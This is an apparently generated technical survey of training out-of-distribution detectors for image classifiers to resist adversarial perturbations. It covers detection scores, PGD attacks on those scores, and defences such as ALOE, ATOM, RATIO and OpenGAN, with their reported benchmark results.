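# Training out-of-distribution detectors to withstand adversarial perturbation: discriminators, generated outliers and robust features

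## What an out-of-distribution detector does and how it is attacked

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection tests whether an input to a machine learning model comes from the same distribution as the model's training data. Inputs from that distribution are called in-distribution and together form the closed set. A detector should flag all other inputs, called outliers, so that a person or a more cautious procedure can handle them. According to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), Hendrycks and Gimpel named the task in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016). They worried about classifiers that fail without warning, such as a medical model that confidently diagnoses a case it should have passed to a doctor.

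A detector is a neural network, or a formula applied to the outputs of one, so it shares a well-known weakness of neural networks. A change to the pixels too small for a person to notice can reverse its decision. An attacker can search for such a change to get an outlier accepted or a legitimate input rejected. Since about 2019, researchers have tried to train detectors that resist these attacks.

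### A flower and a ten-class classifier

CIFAR-10 is a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes: airplanes, cars, birds, cats, deer, dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks. Suppose a classifier trained on it receives a picture of a flower. The network computes one number per class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits $l_1, \dots, l_{10}$ into probabilities, $p_c = e^{l_c} / \sum_j e^{l_j}$. These add up to 1 whatever the picture shows. The classifier might give "frog" a probability of 62% and spread the rest over the other nine classes, because it has no output for "none of these".

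An OOD detector computes a detection score and compares it with a threshold. Suppose the score is the highest of the ten probabilities and the threshold is 0.7. The flower scores 0.62, so the detector flags it as an outlier. Raising the threshold catches more outliers but also rejects more ordinary photographs of cats, so the best setting depends on which mistake is worse.

To compare detectors without settling that question, researchers mostly report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the probability that a detector scores a random outlier as more anomalous than a random in-distribution input. A perfect detector gets 1, and random guessing gets 0.5. AUROC doesn't depend on how common outliers are, so when they are rare, most of the alarms from a detector with a high AUROC can still be false.

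A classifier's top probabilities can also rank inputs well even when they are inaccurate as measures of confidence. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its top probability averaged 91%, far too high for inputs that contain no digit. But real digits usually scored even higher, so the AUROC for telling digits from noise was 0.90.

Some outliers are harder to detect than others. When CIFAR-10 is the in-distribution dataset, the handwritten digits of MNIST are far outliers because they look nothing like photographs. CIFAR-100 contains the same kind of photograph in a hundred other classes, such as pickup trucks, so its images are near outliers. *OpenOOD* (2022), a benchmark for detectors, defines near outliers as those that differ from the in-distribution data only in what they depict, and far outliers as those that also differ obviously in style.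 *Understanding the properties and limitations of contrastive learning for Out-of-Distribution detection* (2022) instead measures how readily classifiers confuse the two datasets. It averages the probability, according to several classifiers, that the outliers belong to an in-distribution class, takes the logarithm, and sorts pairs of datasets by the result.

*Towards Open World Detection* (2025) still lists CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet as near outlier sets, and MNIST, SVHN (house numbers), textures and Places365 (scenes) as far ones. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) counts most of the outlier sets in the literature as far, so a detector can have a good published average and still be poor at detecting near outliers, which are harder to detect.

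### Four scores

Four scores recur in the experiments on robustness. All of them work on top of an existing classifier.

The maximum softmax probability (MSP) is the score from the flower example, $s_{\mathrm{MSP}}(x) = \max_c p_c(x)$. The detector treats inputs with high scores as in-distribution. With ten classes, the score is always at least 0.1.

The Mahalanobis distance skips the probabilities and measures how far an input lies from the training data inside the network. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, take the features $z$, meaning the output of the layer just before the classification layer. They compute the mean $\mu_k$ of the training features in each class $k$ and one covariance matrix $\Sigma$ for all classes together, and score an input by its nearest class:

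$$\mathrm{MD}_k(z) = (z-\mu_k)^T \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu_k), \qquad s_{\mathrm{MD}}(x) = -\min_k \mathrm{MD}_k(z).$$

The inverse covariance gives more weight to deviations in directions where the training features hardly vary. Because of the minus sign, a high score again indicates an in-distribution input.

The relative Mahalanobis distance subtracts a background term. Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, fit one more Gaussian to the whole training set without regard to labels, call the distance to it $\mathrm{MD}_0$, and use

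$$s_{\mathrm{RMD}}(x) = -\min_k \left[\mathrm{MD}_k(z) - \mathrm{MD}_0(z)\right],$$

with high meaning in-distribution. Their reason was a specific failure. With CIFAR-100 as the closed set and CIFAR-10 as the outliers, the two groups differed clearly along only the 120 directions of greatest variance. The many remaining directions added about the same amount to every input's distance and swamped the difference. Subtracting $\mathrm{MD}_0$ cancels most of that shared amount, and the AUROC rose from 0.749 to 0.810.

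The gain depends on the network, though. With a large pre-trained vision transformer fine-tuned on CIFAR-100, the plain distance reached 0.944 and the relative distance 0.931. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) used a more ordinary network, ResNet18, and again found the plain distance weak on near outliers.

OpenMax adds an "unknown" class for inputs, such as the flower, that belong to none of the training classes. Bendale and Boult (2015), in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, average the logits of the correctly classified training images in each class, then fit a Weibull distribution (a standard model of extreme values) to the largest distances from that average. At test time, OpenMax reduces the highest logits according to how extreme the input's distance from each class average is, and uses the total amount removed as the logit for "unknown".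 It then applies softmax to all the classes, including "unknown". A high "unknown" probability indicates an out-of-distribution input, unlike the other three scores, which are higher for in-distribution inputs.

### Attacking the score

Bendale and Boult considered adversarial images. OpenMax rejected an image of a hammerhead shark altered to pass as a scuba diver, because its logits were very different from a typical scuba diver's. They expected OpenMax to accept a hammerhead altered to pass as a great white. In both cases the attacker wants to change the label. An attacker who knows about the detector can target the detection score instead, because each of the four scores is differentiable with respect to the pixels.

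The standard method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, studied for classifiers. Let $s(x)$ be a detection score with high meaning in-distribution. Set $d = -1$ if the input is in-distribution, to push its score towards "out", and $d = +1$ if it is an outlier, to push its score towards "in". The attack starts at the original image $x$, or at a random point close to it, and repeats

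$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_{\epsilon}\left(x_t + \alpha \, d \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x s(x_t))\right).$$

The gradient shows whether brightening or darkening each pixel value raises the score. Each value moves by the same small step $\alpha$ in the direction that makes detection worse. The projection $\Pi_\epsilon$ moves any value more than $\epsilon$ from the original back to that limit, and keeps all values between 0 and 1. Some papers reverse the score's meaning and flip the signs to match. In *Adversarially Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Lyapunov-Stabilized Embeddings* (Mirzaei and Mathis, 2024), a high score means out-of-distribution, so the attack raises the score for in-distribution inputs and lowers it for outliers.

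The limit $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget. A common choice for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, or eight of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, and the attacker changes each one in whichever direction pushes the detector's score toward the wrong answer. To a first approximation, the score shifts by $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute values of all 3,072 partial derivatives, so many tiny effects can add up to a large change. The approximation gets worse as the image moves away from its starting point, which is why PGD recomputes the gradient at each step.

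*Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* (Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2022) uses a step size of $2.5\,\epsilon/N$ for an attack of $N$ steps. With ten steps and a budget of $\epsilon = 8/255$, each step moves a value by 2/255. Ten steps in the same direction would move it by 2.5 times the budget, so projection is needed to keep the perturbation within the budget.

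Lee and colleagues had already used the same kind of step to improve detection. Before scoring a test image, they changed it slightly in the direction that raises its Mahalanobis score, which helped to separate the closed set from the outliers. With CIFAR-10 as the closed set and SVHN as the outliers, this raised the AUROC from 0.939 to 0.983. Since one small step can help this much, several steps chosen to defeat the detector could do serious harm.

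An end-to-end attack follows the gradient of the score through every part of the detector. An attack on the classifier's label may leave the detector's decision unchanged. If an attacker turns a confident "cat" into a confident "dog", the label is wrong, but the MSP is still high and the detector still correctly accepts the photograph as in-distribution. Surviving label attacks is therefore weak evidence that a detector is robust. Two 2022 papers attacked the scores themselves. *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* targeted strong near-outlier detectors, and Azizmalayeri and colleagues drove almost every earlier defence they tested below chance.

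### Counting the damage

Robustness experiments report the AUROC in up to four settings. In the clean setting, no inputs are perturbed. In the "In" setting, the attacker perturbs only the in-distribution inputs, in "Out" only the outliers, and in "In-and-Out" both. A small example shows why "In-and-Out" is so much harder than the other two attacks. Suppose a higher score means that an input looks more in-distribution, three in-distribution inputs score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, three outliers score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the attacker can move any score by 0.24.

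| Setting | In-distribution scores | Outlier scores | Pairs in the right order | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.90, 0.80, 0.60 | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 9 of 9 | 1 |
| In | 0.66, 0.56, 0.36 | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 8 of 9 | 0.89 |
| Out | 0.90, 0.80, 0.60 | 0.74, 0.54, 0.44 | 8 of 9 | 0.89 |
| In-and-Out | 0.66, 0.56, 0.36 | 0.74, 0.54, 0.44 | 4 of 9 | 0.44 |

Attacking one side reverses only the pairs whose scores differ by less than 0.24, and the only such pair is 0.6 and 0.5. Attacking both sides reverses all five pairs whose scores differ by less than 0.48. Azizmalayeri and colleagues also note that attacking both sets effectively doubles the budget. A paper that reports only one-sided attacks can therefore make a fragile detector look robust.

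An AUROC of 0.44 is worse than chance. At an AUROC of 0, which Mirzaei and Mathis call "fully compromised", the detector rates every outlier as more in-distribution than every input that really is in-distribution. Inverting the score, the usual statistical remedy for a detector that does worse than chance, would not help here, because the attacker would push scores in the opposite direction and the inverted detector would be wrong nearly all the time on unperturbed inputs.

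In a real network, how far an attacker can move the score varies from input to input and depends on the training, rather than being fixed at 0.24. A defender can try to widen the gap between the two groups or make the score less sensitive to the pixels. Most methods from the following years try to do some of both.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training is the usual way of making a network less sensitive. Mądry and colleagues write it as a problem with two levels,

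$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\mathrm{in}}} \left[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \right],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters, $L$ for its loss on image $x$ with label $y$, and $\delta$ for the perturbation. The condition $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$ is the budget again: no pixel value may change by more than $\epsilon$. The inner maximum is the attack, and the outer minimum is ordinary training on the attacked images. In practice one runs PGD on each batch against the current network, updates the parameters on the perturbed images, and starts over with the next batch. This is expensive. Ten attack steps mean about ten additional passes forwards and backwards through the network for every update.

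If the inner maximum were computed exactly, a small loss would guarantee that no perturbation within the budget does much harm, but PGD only approximates that maximum. Mądry and colleagues restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around single images and found that the losses clustered tightly, without extreme outliers. They conjectured from this that other gradient-based attacks would not do much better. This is decent evidence but not a proof. Under the strongest attacks in their tests, their 2017 networks kept 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and more than 89% on MNIST.

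The formula is incomplete for a detector because it averages only over in-distribution images. It does not constrain the detector's output on an out-of-distribution image such as a flower, perturbed or not.

### Training on outliers, real and generated

Outlier exposure fills the hole with pictures of other things. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, train on an auxiliary set of real outliers, $D_{\mathrm{out}}$, which must not overlap with the outliers in the test. For the MSP score they minimise

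$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\mathrm{in}}}\left[-\log p_y(x)\right] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\mathrm{out}}}\left[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{c=1}^{K} \log p_c(x)\right].$$

The first term is the usual classification loss. The second is smallest when the network assigns equal probability to all $K$ classes, so with ten classes it pushes an outlier's top probability down towards 0.1. The weight $\lambda$ was 0.5 in their image experiments.

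The outliers for CIFAR-10 came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a huge scrape of the web, with the CIFAR pictures removed. The average AUROC over several unseen outlier sets rose from 0.893 to 0.978 for CIFAR-10 and from 0.731 to 0.879 for CIFAR-100. These 2018 results, measured on clean images, show that a detector can learn something general from a broad sample of outliers, but they don't show whether the improvement holds under attack.

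Hendrycks and colleagues also tried creating outliers by distorting images with noise, but the classifier quickly memorised the noise pattern and got no better at detecting anything new. They concluded that real and diverse data was enough. Researchers working on robust detectors have since had reason to revisit that conclusion.

A generative adversarial network (GAN) can produce less predictable outliers than added noise. It consists of two networks in competition, and *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) describes the simplest version as a zero-sum game. The generator $G$ turns a vector of random numbers $z$ into an artificial image. The discriminator $D$ receives either a real image or an artificial one and outputs the probability that it is real. They play for

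$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\mathrm{in}}}\left[\log D(x)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{z}\left[\log(1 - D(G(z)))\right].$$

The discriminator's updates raise this value by pushing $D$ towards 1 on real images and towards 0 on artificial ones. The generator's updates lower it by making images that the discriminator classifies as real. Training alternates between the two.

Most users of GANs want the generator and throw the discriminator away. For outlier detection the discriminator is the useful half, since $D(x)$ is already a detection score with high meaning in-distribution. How good a score it is depends on what the generator makes. If $p_{\mathrm{in}}(x)$ is the density of real images at $x$ and $p_G(x)$ that of artificial ones, the best possible discriminator against a fixed generator outputs

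$$D(x) = \frac{p_{\mathrm{in}}(x)}{p_{\mathrm{in}}(x) + p_G(x)}.$$

A generator that copied the training data perfectly would make this 1/2 on every real image, and $D$ would be useless as a detector. But if the generator never produces anything resembling a flower, both densities are practically zero at the flower. The objective then does not constrain $D$ there, and the flower's score depends on how the network happens to extrapolate.

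## First defences: adversarial training with outlier images, 2019 to 2021

The loss in outlier exposure covers only the training outliers themselves, so a model can still give confident answers on slightly altered copies of them. Chen, Li and colleagues (2020) measured the effect in *ATOM*, using a detector trained with outlier exposure and a threshold that accepted 95% of CIFAR-10 images. The detector wrongly accepted 3.66% of unperturbed outliers and 99.94% of the same outliers after an attack with a budget of 8/255.

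The natural fix is to perturb the outliers during training, as adversarial training already does with in-distribution images. Most early defences did this, but they differed in which outliers they used and whether they also perturbed the in-distribution images. One defence, OSAD, used no outliers and instead tried to improve the network's features.

### Low confidence in a ball around noise

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, started from a theorem about networks that use the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Most image classifiers of the time used it. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions and computes a linear function plus a constant in each. As almost any input $x$ is multiplied by a growing number $\alpha$, $\alpha x$ eventually stays in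 one region. There the gap between the highest logit and the others grows in proportion to $\alpha$, so the top probability approaches 1. The proof requires only that the logits of different classes respond differently to the input in that region, which nearly always holds.

Pixel values stop at 1, so nobody can scale a real image without limit and the theorem doesn't strictly apply to images. But it convinced Hein and colleagues that adjusting the softmax output afterwards would not be enough, and that training itself had to change. Their method is adversarial confidence enhanced training (ACET), which minimises

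$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\mathrm{in}}}\left[-\log p_y(x)\right] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D_{\mathrm{out}}}\left[\max_{\|u-z\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\; \max_c \log p_c(u)\right].$$

The first term is the ordinary classification loss on unperturbed images. For the second term, PGD searches the neighbourhood of an outlier $z$ for the image $u$ that maximises the classifier's top class probability, and training then lowers that probability.

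Hein and colleagues used noise as their outliers. They made half of it by scrambling the pixels of training images and half from random pixel values, then blurred both kinds to add larger structure. They preferred noise to a collection of photographs because it doesn't require guessing which outliers will turn up. Noise also permits a large perturbation budget, which they set at 0.3 (about 77/255). A perturbation of that size could turn a photograph into an image that the classifier ought to recognise, but this practically never happens with noise.

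At test time they attacked fresh noise of the same kind with 200 PGD steps, compared with 40 in training. With CIFAR-10 as the closed set, an ordinary network gave the attacked noise an average top probability of 1.000, for an AUROC of 0.035. A network trained on the same noise without perturbations did no better, with an AUROC of 0.032. ACET lowered the average top probability to 0.112 and raised the AUROC to 0.999, with a classification error of 8.44%, compared with 8.87% for the ordinary network. Training on perturbed noise therefore made the detector robust to this attack without reducing accuracy.

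Noise is an easy case, however, and Hein and colleagues did not attack real outlier images. On unperturbed outlier images, ACET raised the AUROC for SVHN from 0.850 to 0.981, but the AUROC for CIFAR-100, the near outliers, barely changed (0.856 before and 0.852 after). Later work kept ACET's second term and replaced the noise with photographs.

### Perturbing cats as well as flowers

ACET protects against an outlier that passes for a familiar object. Chen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks*, pointed out that the opposite mistake can be just as harmful. If an attacker alters a stop sign so that the detector rejects it, a car may fail to stop. Their method, adversarial learning with inlier and outlier exposure (ALOE), perturbs both kinds of input:

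$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\mathrm{in}}}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} -\log p_y(x+\delta)\right] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\mathrm{out}}}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{c=1}^{K}\log p_c(x+\delta)\right].$$

Suppose the in-distribution image is a cat and the outlier is a flower. In the first term, PGD searches for the perturbation that most reduces the probability of "cat", and the network trains on the perturbed image with the label "cat", because the change is too small to alter what the image shows. In the second term, PGD searches for the perturbation that makes the output least uniform, and the network trains to give each of the ten classes a probability of 0.1 on the perturbed flower. After training, a perturbed cat should still have a high maximum softmax probability and a perturbed flower a low one. The loss reduces to that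 of outlier exposure if the two maxima are removed, and to that of Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training if the second term is removed.

Chen and colleagues took their training outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images and set $\lambda$ to 0.5. They tested on six other sets of house numbers, textures and scenes. Their attack went for the detection score and perturbed both groups: in-distribution images towards a uniform output and outliers towards a confident one. The budget was 1/255 in training and in the main test, with two PGD steps in training and ten in the test. These are the average AUROCs:

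| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, In-and-Out | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, In-and-Out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.916 | 0.103 | 0.719 | 0.024 |
| Outlier exposure | 0.985 | 0.251 | 0.877 | 0.029 |
| Adversarial training without outliers | 0.872 | 0.667 | 0.718 | 0.413 |
| Adversarial training with unperturbed outliers | 0.978 | 0.784 | 0.846 | 0.538 |
| ALOE | 0.983 | 0.913 | 0.837 | 0.612 |

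Perturbing the in-distribution images brings the largest improvement under attack. Adding outliers helps further, and perturbing those outliers helps again.

The paper's headline figure is higher, a gain of 58.4 percentage points on CIFAR-10, from 0.343 to 0.927. This is the gain of ALOE over outlier exposure when both use ODIN, a score that divides the logits by a large constant and slightly alters each image to raise the model's confidence before taking the top probability. The attack used the gradient of the plain softmax output and omitted ODIN's two extra operations, so the 0.913 for ALOE alone is the better measurement.

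A budget of 1/255 is tiny, but it was enough for the paper's first purpose, which was to show that existing detectors collapse under almost any attack. It also left no doubt that a perturbed image still belonged to its original class. Training at this budget barely reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10, where ALOE classified 93.9% of clean images correctly, against 94.1% for ordinary training, but on CIFAR-100 accuracy fell from 75.3% to 71.6%. Azizmalayeri and colleagues later objected that images don't visibly change at 8/255 either, and tested ALOE at that budget.

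The ALOE paper already showed weaker detection at larger perturbation budgets. On CIFAR-10, the AUROC was 0.833 at 2/255, 0.735 at 3/255 and 0.755 at 4/255. The small rise at 4/255 may be chance, because Chen and colleagues ran each experiment once. At that budget, a threshold that accepted 95% of attacked in-distribution images also accepted 83% of attacked outliers.

The two groups also disagreed about what a detector should do with a perturbed image of a cat. Hein and colleagues treated images that fool the classifier as something to detect. On CIFAR-10, ACET raised the AUROC for separating such images from clean ones from 0.034 to 0.512, which they counted in its favour. Chen and colleagues treated the perturbed cat image as in-distribution, so a detector that rejects it has made a mistake. The "In" setting is based on this second view, which seems right for a detector of unfamiliar objects,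 because otherwise an attacker could shut down a system by getting its ordinary inputs rejected.

### A different measure of distance

Augustin, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability*, arrived at the same loss in a different way. Their method, RATIO, replaces the limit on the change to each pixel value with a limit on the $\ell_2$ norm of the changes, which is the square root of the sum of their squares. With an $\ell_2$ limit of 1, an attacker can change a few pixels a lot or change all 3,072 values of a CIFAR image by about 4.6/255 each.

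They chose the $\ell_2$ norm because they also wanted a classifier whose decisions could be explained. Following the network's gradient shows how a picture would have to change to be classified as, say, a deer. In an ordinary network, the resulting change looks like meaningless noise. A network trained against $\ell_2$ perturbations tends to change its classification only when something like antlers appears. Adversarial training on in-distribution images alone had already produced this behaviour, but those networks remained overconfident on outliers.

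RATIO uses a perturbation budget of 0.25 or 0.5 for in-distribution images and 1 for outliers. A larger in-distribution budget lowers clean accuracy. Plain adversarial training on CIFAR-10 reached 94.0% with a budget of 0.25 and 90.8% with 0.5.

In the detection test, Augustin and colleagues perturbed only the outliers. The attack maximised the classifier's highest class probability within an $\ell_2$ distance of 1. It used 100 steps and five random restarts, a much more thorough search than ALOE's ten steps. On CIFAR-10, the AUROC averaged over several outlier sets was 0.016 for an ordinary network, 0.087 for outlier exposure and 0.574 for adversarial training with a budget of 0.5. ACET, retrained on photographs, reached 0.819, and RATIO with the smaller budget reached 0.843. On CIFAR-100, the same version of RATIO reached 0.545, barely above chance.

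RATIO's lead over ACET on CIFAR-10 is hard to interpret because the two used networks of different sizes. On the larger network, ACET's training attack seemed to stop working partway through, and Augustin and colleagues could not train a model that withstood the test. On CIFAR-100, ACET failed even with the smaller network. Adding perturbed in-distribution images appeared to stabilise training, which is a practical reason to perturb both in-distribution and outlier images.

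Training on perturbed outliers also improved classification. With an in-distribution budget of 0.25, the share of CIFAR-10 images still classified correctly under an $\ell_2$ attack of 0.5 rose from 65.0% to 70.5%. Augustin and colleagues suggest that the outliers act as extra training data, since both terms of the loss encourage a constant output across a ball. *HALO* (2025) proposes another single training procedure for resisting attacks on both classification and detection.

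### Mining for useful outliers

Most images in 80 Million Tiny Images look nothing like those in CIFAR-10, so a network soon learns to reject them and gains little from further training on them. Chen and colleagues, who also developed ALOE, found that after 30 epochs (passes through the training data) with random outliers, a network already rejected most of a new random sample with near certainty. ATOM (adversarial training with informative outlier mining) therefore selects outliers afresh for each epoch.

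The classifier gets an extra class for outliers, number $K+1$, and the probability of that class is the detection score. A high score here means out-of-distribution. The loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\mathrm{in}}}\left[-\log p_y(x)\right] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\mathrm{mined}}}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} -\log p_{K+1}(x+\delta)\right],$$

with $\lambda = 1$. For CIFAR-10, mining the set $D_{\mathrm{mined}}$ and training on it works as follows:

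1. Draw 400,000 images at random from 80 Million Tiny Images.
2. Score them, unperturbed, with the current network and sort them from the lowest score to the highest. The images that the network most readily mistakes for CIFAR-10 come first.
3. Skip the first eighth of the list, 50,000 images.
4. Keep the next 100,000 as the outliers for this epoch.
5. Train for one epoch. Perturb half of the outliers in each batch with five PGD steps and a budget of 8/255, and leave the other half clean. Then go back to step 1.

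Skipping the hardest outliers makes sense because many of them are probably unlabelled images of CIFAR-10 classes, such as cats and trucks. The makers of CIFAR-10 picked its images from this collection, and removing the exact copies leaves other images of the same classes behind. Chen and colleagues used separate validation images to choose the fraction to skip, $q$, which was 1/8 for CIFAR-10 and 1/2 for CIFAR-100.

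Chen and colleagues supported the general idea with a simplified model, in which the in-distribution data follow a Gaussian distribution and the detector accepts everything inside a ball whose centre it has to estimate. Only outliers close to the boundary help to locate that centre. They proved that mining these outliers reduces the number of in-distribution examples needed, by a factor that grows with the margin between in-distribution data and outliers. Real images are not Gaussian, so the result illustrates the mechanism but does not guarantee the same benefit on CIFAR-10.

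ATOM never perturbs in-distribution images, in training or testing. Chen and colleagues were concerned with errors on outliers, such as a car mistaking a mailbox for a speed limit sign. Leaving in-distribution images unperturbed also preserved classification accuracy, but it means the results cover only the "Out" setting and do not show how easily an attacker could get a real traffic sign rejected.

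ATOM performed well in that setting. The test attack minimised the outlier probability with 40 PGD steps at 8/255, eight times ALOE's main perturbation budget. ATOM's average AUROC was 0.889 for CIFAR-10 and 0.880 for CIFAR-100, while ACET, retrained on the same photographs at the same budget, got 0.781 and 0.595. When ATOM was trained with mining but no perturbations, its AUROC fell to 0.012 on CIFAR-10, so mining cannot replace adversarial training.

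Chen and colleagues also made 75 corrupted versions of each outlier image, using blur, fog, digital noise and similar corruptions, and kept the version that looked most in-distribution. Although ATOM had not trained on these corruptions, it still reached 0.953 on CIFAR-10, but on CIFAR-100 it accepted 93% of the corrupted outliers at the usual threshold.

How much of the gain comes from choosing hard outliers? The paper's own comparisons suggest a more complicated answer than its title does. Each selection below contains a quarter of the images scored, and the numbers are AUROCs under the 8/255 attack on outliers:

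| Outliers used in training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample, no mining | 0.686 | 0.588 | not reported |
| Hardest quarter ($q = 0$) | 0.731 | 0.658 | 0.980 |
| Skip the hardest 1/8 | 0.889 | 0.875 | 0.829 |
| Skip the hardest 1/4 | 0.948 | 0.827 | 0.713 |
| Skip the hardest 1/2 | 0.952 | 0.880 | 0.656 |
| Easiest quarter ($q = 0.75$) | 0.934 | 0.787 | 0.572 |

With SVHN as the closed set, harder outliers are clearly better. With CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, even the easiest quarter beats a random sample by a wide margin, probably because random samples include leftover images of cats and trucks, and much of the benefit comes from removing them. When Chen and colleagues switched to ImageNet crops with far fewer near-duplicates, the hardest outliers were best for all three closed sets, which fits this explanation. However, these are again single runs, and hard outliers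 did help on clean CIFAR-10 tests, where ATOM accepted 1.7% of outliers, compared with 5.4% with the easiest quarter.

Mining outliers takes little computation, but generating the perturbations takes a lot. On one graphics card, ATOM took 21 hours to train, compared with 5 hours for outlier exposure and 2.5 for ordinary training.

### Doing without outliers

All of these methods need a stock of outliers that somehow represents whatever will turn up later. Shao, Perera and colleagues (2020), in *Open-set Adversarial Defense*, tried to manage with in-distribution images alone. Their argument was that a classifier keeps only the information it needs to tell its own classes apart. If the network also had to retain what an object looks like, unknown objects should end up away from the known ones in its feature space. Their method, usually called OSAD after the paper, combines three tasks:

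$$L = L_{\mathrm{class}} + L_{\mathrm{reconstruct}} + L_{\mathrm{rotate}}.$$

A ResNet-18 encoder turns the perturbed image into features. Each of its four main blocks is followed by a denoising layer, which replaces the features at each position with a weighted average over the other positions, giving similar positions more weight. This averaging should partly cancel out disturbances that vary from place to place.

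The classification term is standard adversarial training on these features. For the reconstruction term, a decoder $G$ tries to recover the clean image from the features $F(x_{\mathrm{adv}})$ of the perturbed image, with loss $\|x - G(F(x_{\mathrm{adv}}))\|_2^2$. This rewards features that keep the details of the image and drop the perturbation. For the rotation term, the network receives an image rotated by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and perturbed to hide the rotation, and must predict the angle. This task needs no human labels, and recognising which way up a horse is requires features that capture its shape. At test time, an OpenMax layer on top of the classifier provides the detection score.

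Shao and colleagues trained on six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and used the other four as near outliers. They attacked images from both groups by raising the classifier's loss, using the true label for known classes. Images from the unknown classes have no correct label among the six, so the attack used the class the network predicted. One version of the attack took a single step with a budget of 0.3. The other ran five steps of PGD with a budget the paper does not state.

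Under the single-step attack, the AUROC of an undefended network fell from 0.812 to 0.515, and OSAD restored it to 0.791. Under PGD, OSAD reached 0.706. In a separate comparison on CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained encoder alone scored 0.661 and the complete system scored 0.696, so the other components added little. *Open-set Adversarial Defense with Clean-Adversarial Mutual Learning* (2022) added more elaborate denoising to the design, along with a second classifier that is trained on clean images and learns alongside the first.

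Attacking the classifier was a sensible first choice for Shao and colleagues, because they wanted one system to classify known objects and reject unknown ones, and label attacks were the standard threat to classifiers. The attack reduced an undefended detector to chance, but it is poorly suited to testing detection, especially on outliers. Raising the loss on the predicted class lowers that class's probability, so the attack begins by making the outlier look less familiar, whereas a real attacker would want it to look more familiar.

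In the ALOE experiments, attacking the detection score did far more damage than attacking the classifier. Chen and colleagues perturbed CIFAR-10 images by 1/255 to fool an ordinary classifier, and a detector based on the classifier's top probability wrongly rejected only 11% of them, at a threshold that rejected 5% of clean images. When perturbations of the same size targeted the detection score of both in-distribution and out-of-distribution images, the detector's AUROC fell from 0.916 to 0.103. Azizmalayeri and colleagues later attacked OSAD's detection score directly and found that it shifted drastically.

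## OpenGAN: a discriminator trained on real and generated outliers, 2021

Most of these defences needed a large stock of outlier photographs. *OpenGAN* (Kong and Ramanan, 2021) adds a generator that makes new outliers throughout training. It addresses open-set recognition, in which a system sorts inputs into $K$ known classes and rejects everything else. An ordinary classifier sorts the inputs, and OpenGAN rejects outliers using a discriminator whose output $D(x)$ is the probability that $x$ is in-distribution. Kong and Ramanan did not design OpenGAN to withstand attacks and tested it only on unperturbed images, but the adversarially trained discriminator (ATD) of 2022 adapted its design.

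### Two ideas that fall short alone

The simplest way to use real outliers is to train a binary classifier to separate them from the closed set. It maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\mathrm{in}}}\left[\log D(x)\right] + \lambda_o\, \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\mathrm{out}}}\left[\log(1-D(x))\right].$$

A classifier trained to separate the closed set from outliers can rely on any difference between the two training sets, including differences that don't help it detect other outliers. Kong and Ramanan trained such a classifier on raw pixels, with TinyImageNet (small photographs in 200 classes) as the closed set and MNIST digits as the outliers. It detected new digits almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.999, but did worse than chance on other outliers: 0.411 for CIFAR-10, 0.340 for house numbers and 0.113 for street scenes. It may have learned little more than to accept anything that looked like a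 colour photograph.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples*, had seen the same problem a year before they proposed the Mahalanobis score. They trained a CIFAR-10 classifier to be uncertain about house numbers from SVHN. The AUROC for SVHN rose from 0.466 to 0.999, but the AUROC for TinyImageNet fell from 0.396 to 0.318. When they instead used SVHN as the closed set and CIFAR-10 as the outliers, the AUROC for TinyImageNet rose from 0.646 to 1.000. A detector evidently learns more from varied photographs than from digits. Hendrycks and colleagues' outliers, a broad sample of the web, had also worked well on unseen datasets. The failures therefore count against narrow outlier sets more than against real outliers in general.

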